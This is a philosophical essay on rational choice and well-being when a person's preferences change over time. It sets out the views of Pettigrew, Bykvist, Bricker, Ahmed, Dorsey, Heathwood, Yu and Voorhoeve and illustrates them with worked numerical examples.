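Pettigrew thinks the reasoning fails because people who ask whether they will be glad imagine one future self and compare both options from that self's point of view. He thinks they should instead compare how much each possible future self would value its own life.

Pettigrew illustrates this with a cafeteria that offers two menus. On one, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. On the other, you take a pill that makes you hate both desserts, the ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. He gives no figures, but we can add some, with the dessert you get in bold.

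| | Sorbet | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| **After the pill that makes you love both** | **8** | 10 |
| **After the pill that makes you hate both** | −10 | **−8** |

Whichever menu you choose, you will prefer ice cream to sorbet. But the sorbet menu is better, because you will enjoy your dessert only if you choose that menu. We should compare the diagonal cells of the attitude matrix, which show how much you will like each menu if you choose it. These are 8 for sorbet and −8 for ice cream.

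Pettigrew also objects that the reasoning ignores what the person wants now. He imagines Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high risk of an aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk will be gone in three months. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and prefer having had them. If her later selves would value their lives equally, her present preference for a healthy child is decisive, and she should wait. By the same standard, Harman's decision to work on her paper needs more support, because it also depends on how much she wants to see the movie tonight and how much she would later value having seen it.

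The two explanations lead to different advice if one later self would be much more satisfied than the other. Suppose the fourteen-year-old would be happier with her life if she had a baby now than if she waited. On Harman's explanation, she can set that happiness aside if it comes only from a love she doesn't yet have, but on Pettigrew's she has to give it some weight.

### Preferences that fit limited options

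People sometimes come to want only what is available to them, and philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences. Suppose a girl wants to be a doctor, but her community allows women to work only at home. She grows to love running a household, and at forty she would turn down a place at medical school. It seems wrong to conclude that her community did her no harm, but also wrong to say that the life she loves is bad for her.

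Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be both good and bad for a person, depending on the time from which we judge it. An experience may change someone so much that what they now want is better for them than the alternative would now be. But judged from before the change, a different experience that changed them in another way might have been better for them.

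Suppose that at fifteen the girl could become either a woman who rates her life at home at 6 or a woman who rates her life as a doctor at 9. Medicine is then better for her. By forty, she has become the woman who loves her home, and she would rate a medical career at only 2, so her life at home is now better for her. Pushing her into medical school at forty would do her no good, but her contentment does not excuse the people who kept her out of medicine at fifteen. Terlazzo thinks the point holds on all the most widely defended accounts of well-being, not only the desire theory.

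### Two meanings of "timeless"

We could treat desires from all times alike, favouring neither later desires nor present ones. Philosophers often call this a timeless view, but they also use "timeless" for values that are correct at all times, whatever anyone wants.

Suppose a 25-year-old vegetarian expects to start enjoying meat at forty and continue until eighty. If all their desires count equally and are equally strong, forty years of wanting meat outweigh the years of objecting to it. But if eating meat is always wrong, the later desires don't count, no matter how long they last. Parfit objects that people can't give equal weight to values they think worthless. His objection applies only to counting all desires equally, so someone who believes in timeless values can accept it.

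Equal concern for every part of one's future is a separate idea from counting all one's desires equally. A person can care equally about pain at fifty and at seventy but give no weight to a wish they will have at seventy about how they spent their youth. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, notes that most people who reject the Self-interest Theory because it can conflict with morality still accept its requirement of equal concern. They think, for example, that nobody should put off a pain knowing that this will make it much worse.

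Nagel's defence of timeless reasons in *The Possibility of Altruism* doesn't address how to add up desires. Suppose someone will have a reason to speak Italian in Rome in several weeks. Nagel thinks they have a reason to take lessons now, even if they don't now want to speak Italian there. Even if they must want the trip to go well, he argues that this desire doesn't explain the reason. In his view, they want to prepare because they recognise that they will need the language.

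He supports this with a view about how people should think of themselves. Someone who understands that they last through time sees the present as one of many equally real moments in their life. They can therefore express the reason without mentioning "now", as a reason for them to speak Italian on the first of June. This judgement is the same in May as in June. If it moved them to act only once June arrived, they would be treating their June self as somebody else.

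Parfit's appeal to full relativity challenges this, because it implies that reasons can be relative to times as well as to people. Many people still feel that they should prepare for what they will have reason to do. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer thinks this feeling is right in some cases but not all. The Rome example is an easy case, since the traveller has nothing against speaking Italian.

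Nagel's argument shows, at most, that if a future desire will give someone a reason, they already have that reason now. It also doesn't show that all desires count equally, since the vegetarian can accept the argument and still deny that their later taste for meat will give them any reason to eat it.

### Bricker's prudent person

On Bricker's account in *Prudence* (1980), a prudent person acts to satisfy their past, present and future desires. If a man works all his life on a book that he hopes will make him famous after his death, but stops caring about fame just before he dies, his earlier wish still counts when he decides whether to send the book to a publisher.

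Bricker imagines that at every moment, a person could give a number to each life they might lead. He calculates the timeless value of a life by averaging the numbers the person gives it over their lifetime. This average may not match what the person wants at any particular time.

Bricker averages a person's ratings over time because a total can give the wrong answer when lives differ in length. In his example, a man who has had fifty good years learns that he has incurable cancer. He can die now or live through one more year of severe decline. He has always thought, and always will think, that such a year has no value, and he always rates the shorter life at 101 and the longer one at 100. Adding one rating for each year gives the shorter life 50 × 101 = 5,050 and the longer one 51 × 100 = 5,100. The total is higher for the longer life even though the man never prefers it. The average is correctly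 higher for the shorter life, by 101 to 100.

The average also has problems, as Moreno points out in *The (Im)possibility of Prudence*. Suppose someone lives for fifty years and rates their life at 100 every year. If they lived for seventy years instead, they would rate it at 101 for the first fifty and at 50 for the last twenty. The average falls to about 86, so the longer life counts as worse, even though the person would be slightly more satisfied in the first fifty years and would still value their life in the last twenty.

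If we add up how well each year goes, every extra good year makes a life better. But then a life with decades of agony could be better than an excellent life of normal length, if it also had enough years barely worth living. Moreno shows that this is part of a wider problem, because a theorem from population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes, also applies to lives of different lengths. The theorem shows that several plausible principles can't all be true. So even if every desire counts equally, we still have to decide how to compare a short life with a long one.

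Bricker also considers what to do when a choice will change what a person wants. A would-be philosopher has one job offer, in rural Wyoming. If he turns it down, he will drive a taxi in New York. He hates the idea of country life now and would go on hating it in New York. But if he moved to Wyoming, he would come to love it, and he would be far more satisfied there than in New York.

One test is whether the man prefers the life he ends up with to the alternatives, by the desires he has in that life. Bricker rejects this test because the man could pass it by taking a pill that made him a miserable slave who always preferred his actual life to any other. Bricker instead compares how highly the man would rate his own life in each case, so he thinks the man should move to Wyoming. Pettigrew compares the two menus in the same way.

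It follows that a person can be prudent either by changing the world to fit their desires or by changing their desires to fit the world. An AI built to maximize the satisfaction of a person's desires over their whole life would have the same two options. Bricker tests his account with a pill that would make someone completely satisfied with whatever happened to them. The account seems to imply that people should take it. He replies that such a sharp break in a person's desires would be like death, so the satisfied person would be somebody else. This reply doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone could take a series of weaker pills that each changed them only a little.

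### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew also takes an average, but he allows some selves to count for more than others. He compares a person to a company with a series of chief executives. The present self makes the decision, but on behalf of all the selves.

If an option will certainly lead to a particular life, the value to use in deciding is

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here U₁ is how much the self at the first time values that life, U₂ is how much the self at the second time values it, and so on. Each α is the weight given to one self's valuation. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

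If the person isn't sure what will happen, they work out this value for each possible outcome, multiply it by the outcome's probability and add the results:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × (αₛ,₁Uₛ,₁ + αₛ,₂Uₛ,₂ + … + αₛ,ₙUₛ,ₙ)

In this formula, a is the option and s is one way things could turn out, including how the person's values develop. P(s | a) is the probability of s if the person chooses a. The weights are labeled s because they can differ between outcomes.

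Pettigrew takes the probabilities only from the present self but the values from every self, because all the selves want their beliefs to be true, and so none can complain if the present self relies on its own best estimate. But they don't all want the same things, so they could complain if it relied only on its own values.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. Police work would give her little room to direct herself, and she would find that frustrating now. But if she joins, she will probably come to care more about conformity and less about directing herself. Pettigrew supposes that her three selves would value each career as follows. The future self in each row is the one that career would produce.

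| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Police** | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| **Conservation** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The result depends on how Aneri's past, present and future desires are weighted. With equal weights, police work scores (3 + 3 + 10) ÷ 3, or about 5.3, and conservation scores 5, so she should join the police, although neither her past nor her present self would choose it.

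| Weights (past, present, future) | Police | Conservation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 5.3 | 5 | Police |
| 0, ½, ½ | 6.5 | 5 | Police |
| 0, ¾, ¼ | 4.75 | 5 | Conservation |
| ½, ¼, ¼ | 4.75 | 5 | Conservation |
| 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 5 | Conservation |

Police work is better whenever the future self gets more than 2/7 of the weight, or about 29 percent. The past and present selves agree, so it makes no difference how the rest is divided between them.

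As a police officer, Aneri would value a conservation career at only 1, so she would be very glad of her choice. That number isn't in the calculation because it concerns a life she wouldn't be living. Uncertainty about whether her values will change does affect the result. If they might stay as they are, and she would then always value police work at 3, then with equal weights she should join only if the chance of change is above 6/7, or about 86 percent.

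### Putting different selves on one scale

These sums make sense only if a 5 from one self means the same as a 5 from another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of offering gambles can compare the desires of a single self. But each self's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, so the method doesn't show how to match two selves' scales.

In a group with fixed members, moving the zero point of one member's rating scale doesn't change how the options rank. If we lower that member's ratings by 2, every option's average falls by the same amount. Moving the zero point can change the ranking for Aneri because each career produces a different future self. If we lower all the police officer's ratings by 2, the gaps between them stay the same, but police work now averages about 4.7 and falls below conservation.

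Pettigrew considers several ways of matching the scales. In one, which Harsanyi proposed for comparing different people, Aneri imagines being each of her selves and asks which she would rather be. But the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't imagine well enough what it will be like to be changed by an experience such as becoming a parent.

Another method gives 0 to each self's worst possible outcome and 1 to its best. But then someone could raise the value of everything else, including a lemon ice cream, just by imagining a worse fate.

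We could also look for things that Aneri will always value equally, such as chocolate ice cream. Eating it may add the same amount to her life before and after her desires change, which would help us match the units of the two scales. It wouldn't help us match their zeros, because her selves are rating whole lives. If she eats chocolate ice cream as a police officer, she is also living a police officer's life, which she now values more than she used to.

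Pettigrew's solution is to compare changes over time with differences at one time. Suppose Aneri now values police work at 3 and a job as a park ranger at 10. She might judge that the value she places on police work will rise by as much as today's gap between the two jobs. Her later self would then value police work at 10. Two such judgements, about different outcomes, fix both the zero and the unit.

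This requires less of Aneri than measuring the absolute strength of her desires. But she still has to predict how much her values will change, which is hard for the reasons Paul gives, and a small mistake could change the result. With equal weights, police work is the better choice only if her future self values it at more than 9, so if the true figure is 8 instead of 10, she should choose conservation.

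### What sets the weights

Pettigrew thinks the weight given to another self should depend on how closely it is connected to the present one. He considers three kinds of connection. One is that the present self has benefited from the other's sacrifices, which is his main reason for giving weight to past selves. The others are the memories, beliefs and experiences that the two selves share, and how similar their values are.

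He supports using similar values with the example of Fernando, whose pension scheme offers him a binding agreement to give a tenth of his savings to effective charities when he retires. Fernando wants to sign, but he knows that by then he will want to leave the money to his children.

Suppose Fernando now values signing at 6 and not signing at 4. When he retires, he will value having signed at 4 and not having signed at 8. If his present self has a weight of 0.7 and his future self 0.3, signing scores 5.4 and not signing scores 5.2, so he should sign. If his future self would instead value not having signed at 20, not signing would score 8.8. If the weights stayed fixed, a future self could determine the choice just by wanting something strongly enough. Pettigrew thinks this would be wrong. He argues that a more extreme future self has values further from Fernando's present ones, so its weight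 should fall. It would have to fall below 1/9 for Fernando to sign.

This gives a plausible answer about the pension, but it gives a future self less say the more that self disagrees with the present one. It therefore restores much of the priority for present values that averaging over all selves seemed to remove. It could also change the answer for Aneri, since becoming a police officer would change her values. Someone who thinks each self has an equal claim will see this weighting as a bias towards whichever self happens to be deciding.

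The simplest alternative is to give every self the same weight. Pettigrew objects that this would alienate people from their own decisions. Someone may share few memories, beliefs or values with the person they will be in fifty years, so giving both selves equal weight can feel like a demand from outside. The objection is weaker when one person decides for another. A trustee who looks after someone's money for fifty years isn't any of that person's selves, and need not feel alienated by treating them all equally.

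### Whether changing weights lead to sure losses

If a person gives most weight to their present self, the weights change as time passes, because a different self becomes the present one. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, argues that a closely related view, suggested by Parfit, leaves people open to sure losses. On this view, people can rationally care less about their distant future because they will be less psychologically connected to the person they will be then.

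In Ahmed's example, Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday. By Tuesday, when Wednesday is very close, she values a unit on Thursday at only 0.2 as much.

On Monday, someone offers her 30 extra units on Thursday in exchange for 20 on Wednesday. She accepts, because the 30 units are worth 24 Wednesday units to her. On Tuesday, someone offers her 10 extra units on Wednesday in exchange for 40 on Thursday. She accepts again, because the 40 units are now worth only 8 Wednesday units to her.

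| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 60 | 60 |
| **After Monday's trade** | 40 | 90 |
| **After Tuesday's trade** | 50 | 50 |

Alice has lost 10 units on each day and gained nothing. Someone who cared equally about both days would have accepted Monday's offer and refused Tuesday's.

Ahmed notes that knowing about the second offer in advance wouldn't help her. If she refused the trade on Monday, she would still accept the one on Tuesday, which would leave her with 70 units on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday. On Monday, she would think this even worse than 50 and 50. She needs some way to stop her Tuesday self from trading.

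Caring less about the future doesn't always cause this problem. If Alice's concern fell by the same proportion with each day of delay, she would value Thursday relative to Wednesday in the same way on Monday and Tuesday. But Ahmed argues that psychological connections do not fade at a steady rate. Suppose half of them are memories and half are character traits, and each day Alice loses half of her remaining memories and a fifth of her remaining traits. The connections weaken quickly at first, while she is losing many memories, and more slowly later, when most of the remaining connections are traits. A unit of well-being two days away is then worth 0.68 of a unit one day away, while a unit three days away is worth 0.72 of a unit two days away.

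Ahmed also assumes that Alice discounts the future in the same way every day. If she became more patient at the right rate, she could avoid the loss, but he sees no good reason for her patience to depend on the date. Pettigrew answers that some days leave much stronger memories than others, so a person may be more closely connected to tomorrow's self on the day their child is born than on an ordinary day. But he accepts that many people's days are much alike, and that some people who discount by connectedness are therefore open to sure losses.

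He denies that this makes them irrational. Suppose a friend offers you a ticket to either *Hamilton* or *In the Heights*. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton*, so you pay a little for that ticket instead of taking the other for free. In the afternoon you change your mind and pay to switch, ending up with a ticket you could have had for nothing. Anyone whose preferences change could lose money like this, so if being open to such losses were irrational, every change of preference would be irrational.

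Pettigrew compares this with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities, which can also lead to sure losses. He thinks we can show that someone with such beliefs would do better on average with consistent ones, whatever the truth turned out to be. We can't show the same about changing preferences, because there is no single set of preferences to judge the results by. If you had preferred *In the Heights* all day, you would have saved money in this case. But if you could have chosen only once, in the morning, that preference would have led you to pick a musical that your actual morning self liked less.

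On both Monday and Tuesday, Alice would rather have 60 units on each day than 50, so her selves agree that the two trades together are bad for her. But by her own standards on Tuesday, she is right to accept the second offer, because she values her position after Monday's trade at 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 58 and her final position at 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 60.

Pettigrew has the stronger argument about irrationality, but the losses could still matter in practice. He points out that people have no particular reason to expect the exact series of offers that would exploit them. That is less reassuring if someone who knows how their preferences will change can choose what to offer them and when. Ahmed suggests gym memberships as a possible real example, since many people pay for a year and then rarely go, though they may just have been overconfident. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, observes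 that it is surprisingly hard to explain why some ways of caring about time seem rational and others do not. Giving every self a fixed, equal weight would prevent losses caused by changing weights, but people would then have to give the desires of distant selves as much weight as their present ones.

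## Choices that decide what a person will come to want

Pettigrew gives the example of becoming a parent, a choice that people know will probably change what they value. Such a choice also determines which future self will live with the result. Pettigrew's weighted average lets each possible future self rate only the life it would lead. Bykvist argues for a similar restriction by showing what goes wrong without it.

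### Two cases with no neutral judge

Suppose you are a philosopher with a job offer from Oxford, and you could instead become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. Whichever life you choose, you will come to prefer it to the other.

In the marriage case, whichever option you choose, you will prefer the other. Marrying would give you perfectionist standards that your own marriage would fail to meet, while staying single would leave you with less exacting ones.

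We can use Bykvist's numbers to fill in an attitude matrix for each case.

| | Life in Oxford | Life in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| **Philosopher self** | 0 | −2 |
| **Fiddler self** | 6 | 8 |

| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| **Married self** | −2 | 0 |
| **Single self** | 8 | 6 |

The philosopher would choose Oxford and the fiddler would choose Sweden, so picking the judge settles the answer. You aren't neutral before you choose, either. If you are single now, you probably already have the single self's relaxed view of marriage, which you would lose by marrying. A friend might be impartial, but on the desire theory your good depends on your preferences, not your friend's.

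Some theories that give objective value a role have the same difficulty. They hold that a life is good for someone if it is worthwhile and they endorse it. If married and single life are equally worthwhile, the person's preference may have to break the tie, and we need to know which preference to use.

Bykvist assumes that all the attitudes are equally informed and rational, as he does for periods of one life. Here he adds that they are equally autonomous, so we can't dismiss one self as confused or brainwashed. He also assumes that the lives are equally long and that each self's attitudes to them never change.

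### Two principles that contradict each other

Two principles that seem natural for a desire theorist are inconsistent. Bykvist calls them World-Bound Well-Being and Dominance. According to World-Bound Well-Being, a life is good for a person if and only if they would favour it while leading it. According to Dominance, if a person would prefer one life to another whichever of the two they led, that life is better for them.

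Bykvist's proof needs only four numbers. They could describe someone who would be hard to please in the city and easy to please in the country, but who would prefer city life wherever they lived.

| | City life | Country life |
|---|---|---|
| **City self** | 0 | −2 |
| **Country self** | 8 | 6 |

1. In the city, the person would be neutral about their life (0). By World-Bound Well-Being, city life is not good for them.
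2. In the country, they would favour their life (6), so country life is good for them.
3. A life that isn't good for someone can't be better for them than a life that is. So city life is not better for them than country life.
4. But the city self prefers city life, by 0 to −2, and so does the country self, by 8 to 6. By Dominance, city life is better for them.

City life is therefore both better and not better for this person. The proof uses only whether each self favours its life and which life it prefers. It doesn't add numbers or compare the strength of different selves' attitudes, so doubts about putting different selves on one scale don't affect it.

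In *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* (2010), Bykvist gives a version in which the second principle is that you must prefer what is better for you, and this version also risks inconsistency.

Dominance also causes trouble on its own. It can rank three lives in a circle, much as following the selves whenever they agree did with three periods of one life. Suppose you could also become a farmer, and your possible selves would rank the three careers like this:

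| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Philosopher self** | Farming | Philosophy | Fiddling |
| **Fiddler self** | Philosophy | Fiddling | Farming |
| **Farmer self** | Fiddling | Farming | Philosophy |

The philosopher and the fiddler you could become both prefer philosophy to fiddling, so by Dominance philosophy is better for you than fiddling. For the same reason, fiddling is better than farming, and farming is better than philosophy. Each possible self ranks the three careers consistently, but whichever career you choose, another one is better for you.

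### Attempts to keep both, or to drop one

As the bachelor who thinks marriage is sacred shows, better information may not make the selves agree. Bykvist therefore considers several other ways out.

We could say that a life is good or better only relative to one self's attitudes. Neither life is good relative to the city self, both are good relative to the country self, and city life is better relative to either. These statements are consistent, but Bykvist objects that we wanted to know what is good for the person, not what is good relative to a particular attitude. The statements are also a poor guide to the decision, since both rankings favour the city, where the person would feel nothing for their life.

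Another option is to use your actual preferences. If these are the ones you will have after choosing, then the philosopher's life is better for you if you become a philosopher, and the fiddler's life is better if you become a fiddler. You would then have to know which career you will choose before you could work out which one you ought to choose, and by that point there would be nothing left to decide. We could instead call a choice right if it would be at least as good as the alternatives once you had made it. Both careers pass this test, but in the marriage case neither option does.

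"Actual" could also always refer to the preferences people have in the world as it is, which would stop the answer from varying with the choice. But then we couldn't compare two possible lives for a child whom a couple could have conceived but didn't, because that child has no actual preferences. This reading would also mean that your actual tastes determined how well off you would be as someone with a completely different character. Bykvist thinks this loses one of the main attractions of the desire theory, that it adapts to what a person is like.

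Many economists would drop World-Bound Well-Being and ask only which of two lives a person prefers. City life then comes out ahead of country life. They could defend this result by saying that the person would always regret living in the country. Bykvist replies with a case in which there is no regret:

| | Life 1 | Life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Self 1** | −20 | −20 |
| **Self 2** | 20 | 20 |

Neither self prefers one life to the other, so if only comparisons matter, the lives are equally good. Yet the person would detest living Life 1 and love living Life 2.

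Adding up the columns gives the same wrong answer here, because both totals are 0. It also lets selves who will never exist decide between lives they have nothing to do with. Suppose the selves who would lead two lives, A and B, both rate A at 0 and B at 20. B is clearly better. Then a third life becomes available, and the self who would lead it rates A at 50 and B at 5. The totals are now 50 for A and 45 for B, so A wins. If we tried to avoid this by counting every logically possible self, each liking would be cancelled by an equally strong dislike.

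The remaining approach works along the rows, so a person's well-being depends partly on how they feel about lives they aren't leading. In one version, regret counts against a life. We start with the person's rating of their own life, and if they would prefer another, we subtract the gap between the two ratings. This looks sensible when two selves each rate their own life at 5, but one rates the alternative at 2 and the other rates it at 10. The contented self gets 5, and the envious one gets 5 − (10 − 5) = 0.

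But the method fails when people can imagine something wonderful. In the earlier example, both selves rate life A at 0 and life B at 20. Suppose the self who leads B would rate a blissful third life at 100, while the self who leads A would rate it at 0.

| | Rating of own life | Best alternative | Value with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading A** | 0 | 20 | 0 − 20 = −20 |
| **Leading B** | 20 | 100 | 20 − 80 = −60 |

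B now counts as a bad life, much worse than A, even though the person would love B and feel nothing for A. This is true even if nobody could bring about the blissful life.

Bykvist also thinks this method counts regret twice. He discusses an example from the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, in which someone is satisfied with their career but deeply regrets never having written a book that expressed their best ideas. The regret matters, but the numbers in the matrix already measure how the person feels about their whole life, including that career and that regret.

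Another version counts unfulfilled wishes for other lives against the life a person has. Someone who would love any of ten lives, and who gets their favourite, would have nine unfulfilled wishes. As Bykvist puts it, "the absence of a good does not make a bad," and it is hard to believe that these wishes make the person's life worse.

### Letting each self rate only its own life

Bykvist keeps World-Bound Well-Being and gives up Dominance. We compare two possible lives by asking how much the person would favour each one if they were leading it, so only the diagonal of the matrix counts.

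| | Ratings on the diagonal | Better life |
|---|---|---|
| **Career** | Oxford 0, Sweden 8 | Sweden |
| **Marriage** | Married −2, single 6 | Single |
| **City or country** | City 0, country 6 | Country |

You should therefore stay single, even though you will wish you were married. The single self's rating of 8 for married life is misleading, because you can't marry and keep the attitude behind it. One of the main lessons of Bykvist's earlier work on prudence is that how you would feel about a life if you didn't lead it is irrelevant to whether you should choose it.

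The drawback is that the method can overrule all of a person's possible selves. It can favor life in the country even though the person would say the city was better whether they lived in the country or the city. Bykvist can answer that each self compares the two lives from a single point of view, which would change if the person moved.

Moreno's objection to using the diagonal across time has less force here. The young adventurer's quiet old age will actually happen, but if you become a fiddler, your life as an Oxford philosopher never happens, so nothing in it can frustrate you.

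In all three examples, the signs of the numbers are enough to decide the case, because the person would favour one life and be neutral about or dislike the other. If they would favour both, we have to compare how strongly two different selves favour their lives. Bykvist points out that people make similar comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He suggests measuring how much a self favours its life by how much it prefers that life to something it is indifferent to. That still requires a common scale for the two selves, which is the problem Pettigrew tried to solve for Aneri.

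McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, broadly accepts Bykvist's solution and advises creating whichever self will have the higher level of well-being. This leaves open what determines that level. Someone who thinks that frustrated preferences for other lives make people worse off could accept the advice and still disagree with Bykvist about whom to become. So much of the dispute is about how to measure how well a single life goes, and would remain even if preferences never changed.

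The diagonal also depends heavily on the assumption that all the attitudes are autonomous. Suppose a controlling husband gradually trains his wife to love obeying him, until she would rate her life at 9. Without the assumption, the diagonal would favour this life over an independent one that she would rate at 7. To exclude the obedient life, a theorist has to say which ways of changing someone's attitudes leave them autonomous. The theorist can't settle this by looking only at the attitudes, since a woman who loves obedience may also approve of how she came to love it. The question becomes pressing when another person or an AI system can influence which self a person becomes.

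### Changing the attitude instead of the life

Like Bricker's account of prudence, the diagonal lets people gain by changing their desires to fit the world. If you rate your present life at 3, coming to rate it at 8 would be as good for you as moving to a different life that you would rate at 8.

On Bykvist's version of the theory, something makes your life better only if you have a positive attitude toward it. This means you can't benefit by acquiring a strong aversion to headaches and then not having any, as you could if every preference counted. Most people dislike headaches but are neutral about not having one, so avoiding a headache adds nothing good to their lives. But if a pill made you love the life you already have, his theory would count that as a gain.

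Dorsey (2018) argues in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* that this result conflicts with common sense about prudence. His example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to become an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests, which she would pass, or take a pill that would permanently replace her ambition with an equally strong desire to be an Air Force pilot. Either way, she would have a career she wanted just as much. Dorsey thinks she ought to take the tests, even from a purely self-interested point of view.

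Dorsey's solution is to separate how well off an action would make someone from what they have reason to do. Faith has a reason to pursue being an astronaut because it would be good for her as she is now, whereas being a pilot would be good for her only if she took the pill. On Dorsey's view, a fact can't be a reason for an action if it becomes a reason only when the person performs that action. He accepts that she would be equally well off either way, but thinks that by taking the pill she would be changing what is good for her rather than responding to it.

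*From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change* (Heathwood, 2024) argues that the example is misleading. Many people dislike mind-altering pills, becoming an astronaut seems a greater achievement than remaining a pilot, and Faith has long wanted to be an astronaut. Heathwood removes these features one by one. Suppose there is no pill, but Faith would come to prefer remaining a pilot if she thought about her decision a little longer. Dorsey's principle seems to imply that she should stop thinking and take the tests.

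The case of Riesen, who must paint his new house white or gray, lacks the other two features. He has no earlier wishes about it, and neither colour is better than the other. He prefers white now, but if he thought longer he would come to prefer gray, without learning anything new. He will be happy with whichever colour he picks. On Dorsey's view, it seems that he should pick white at once, but on Heathwood's it makes no difference which he does.

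Heathwood's last case is about Steven, who is severely depressed and will go on living in Fargo, North Dakota. Either of two drugs would cure him. One would also make him prefer cold weather, and the other warm weather. At present he doesn't care about the weather or about whether he will like it. He should obviously take the drug that would make him prefer the cold, but the reason to take it exists only if he does.

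Heathwood adds that we can agree with Dorsey about Faith without separating reasons from well-being. Sidgwick described a view on which a person's future good is what they would desire now if they could accurately foresee and fully imagine the consequences of each option. Faith now wants to be an astronaut, so on that view she would be better off as one. But this makes her good depend on her present desires, which raises again the problem of the person who wants pushpin today and will want poetry for the rest of their life.

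Everyday examples also count against Dorsey's view. *Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) describes someone who prefers Japanese food but would love Burmese food far more if they tried it, and who surely has some reason to try it. Someone else wants to be a violinist but has no talent for music and a great deal for engineering, and would be much happier as an engineer who no longer wanted to play. A man who badly wants to be taller can't grow, but he might learn to like his height.

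Dorsey considers a similar case, in which someone has an impossible wish that they don't much care about. He says that a theorist could allow gains in well-being to provide some reasons, even if very weak ones. This would partly answer Yu, who claims only that the people in these examples have some reason to change. It would also explain Steven's choice, since nothing else favours either drug. It doesn't help with Riesen, whose stronger reason would still be to pick white immediately. It is much easier to believe that a painter's customer may go on thinking than that Faith would make a mistake by taking the pill, so Heathwood's case is good evidence against the general principle.

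### Hidden desires

Yu tries to explain why taking the pill seems wrong while keeping the link between reasons and well-being. Readers probably assume Faith has other desires the example doesn't mention. She may want to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, to avoid changing her mind artificially, or to live a meaningful life in which her efforts lead to success. Any one of these desires would give her a reason to refuse the pill.

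One might object that the pill could also give Faith opposite desires, such as a desire to have changed her mind artificially. Yu answers with a numerical example in which Faith's career desire has a strength of 5 and her hidden desire has a strength of 3.

| | Takes the tests | Takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| **No hidden desire** | 5 | 5 |
| **Hidden desire** | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| **Pill adds an opposite desire of 3** | 8 | 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 |
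| **Pill adds an opposite desire of 6** | 8 | 5 − 3 + 6 = 8 |

The options are equal only when the opposite desire is twice as strong as the hidden one. Yu accepts that neither option would then be more prudent, but suggests that Faith might still have other reasons to refuse, such as self-respect.

These figures depend on when a desire counts. The pill removes Faith's desire to be an astronaut, and Yu subtracts nothing for that. If the pill also removes the hidden desire, it seems we shouldn't subtract anything for that either. With an opposite desire of 3, taking the pill would then score 5 + 3 = 8, the same as taking the tests. If desires still count after the pill has removed them, we should also subtract 5 for the lost ambition, which gives Faith a reason to refuse the pill even without a hidden desire. Yu's explanation works best when the pill changes only Faith's career ambition, so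 that she still wishes she hadn't taken it.

Yu's comparison with a child choosing ice cream is more persuasive. The child wants chocolate, but could replace that desire with an equally strong one for vanilla and get vanilla instead. If she has no other desires about it, the two options seem equally good for her. Faith's case feels different because it is hard to imagine an adult who doesn't care what happens to her deepest ambition.

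### Wants about one's own wants

Faith's wish to keep her ambition is a want about her own wants. Such wants are about which of a person's possible selves should exist. Voorhoeve argues in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that they matter a great deal to that question but can't settle it, because they change too.

Voorhoeve distinguishes limited preferences from extended preferences. Limited preferences rank situations with the person's preferences held fixed. Extended preferences rank combinations of a situation and a set of preferences. For example, someone who loves fine food might prefer a life in which they cared about music instead.

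People who didn't care which values they had would lack much of what gives most lives their direction. Being committed to ending world poverty involves wanting to go on caring about it, and loving a partner involves trying to sustain that love. Voorhoeve therefore thinks that if we measure welfare by preferences, we should use extended preferences.

Suppose Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school, acquire a banker's values and become a successful banker. His extended preferences put every combination of a life and a set of values on a scale from 0 to 1. For him, the best combination is being a successful artist with an artist's values, and the worst is being a struggling artist with a banker's values. He rates his present life at 0.8, so he would be indifferent between keeping it and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of the best combination and a 20 percent chance of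 the worst. He rates the banker's life, with a banker's values, at only 0.3. But if he became a banker, he would rate that life at 1.

If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, banking scores higher, 1 to 0.8. Bykvist makes the same kind of comparison. Voorhoeve objects that this method ignores Paul's interest in staying the sort of person he wants to be. Helping him keep his love of art would count as less valuable to him than turning him into a satisfied banker.

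We could use his present preferences instead, which favour art by 0.8 to 0.3. But suppose he becomes a banker anyway, through the influence of friends or just over time, and someone offers to change him back. The offer would make him better off by his old preferences but worse off by the ones he now has. Unless something like coercion caused the change, it seems wrong to judge his life by values he no longer holds.

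A compromise that weights Paul's preferences by how long he has them has both faults. If he has been an artist for thirty years and a banker for ten, evening classes to revive his taste for art would count as good for him, even if he saw no value in them.

Asking which extended preferences Paul wants to have would not help either. He may want to keep an artist's view of which values are worth having if he is an artist, and a banker's if he is a banker. A pill powerful enough to change his values could also change these wants.

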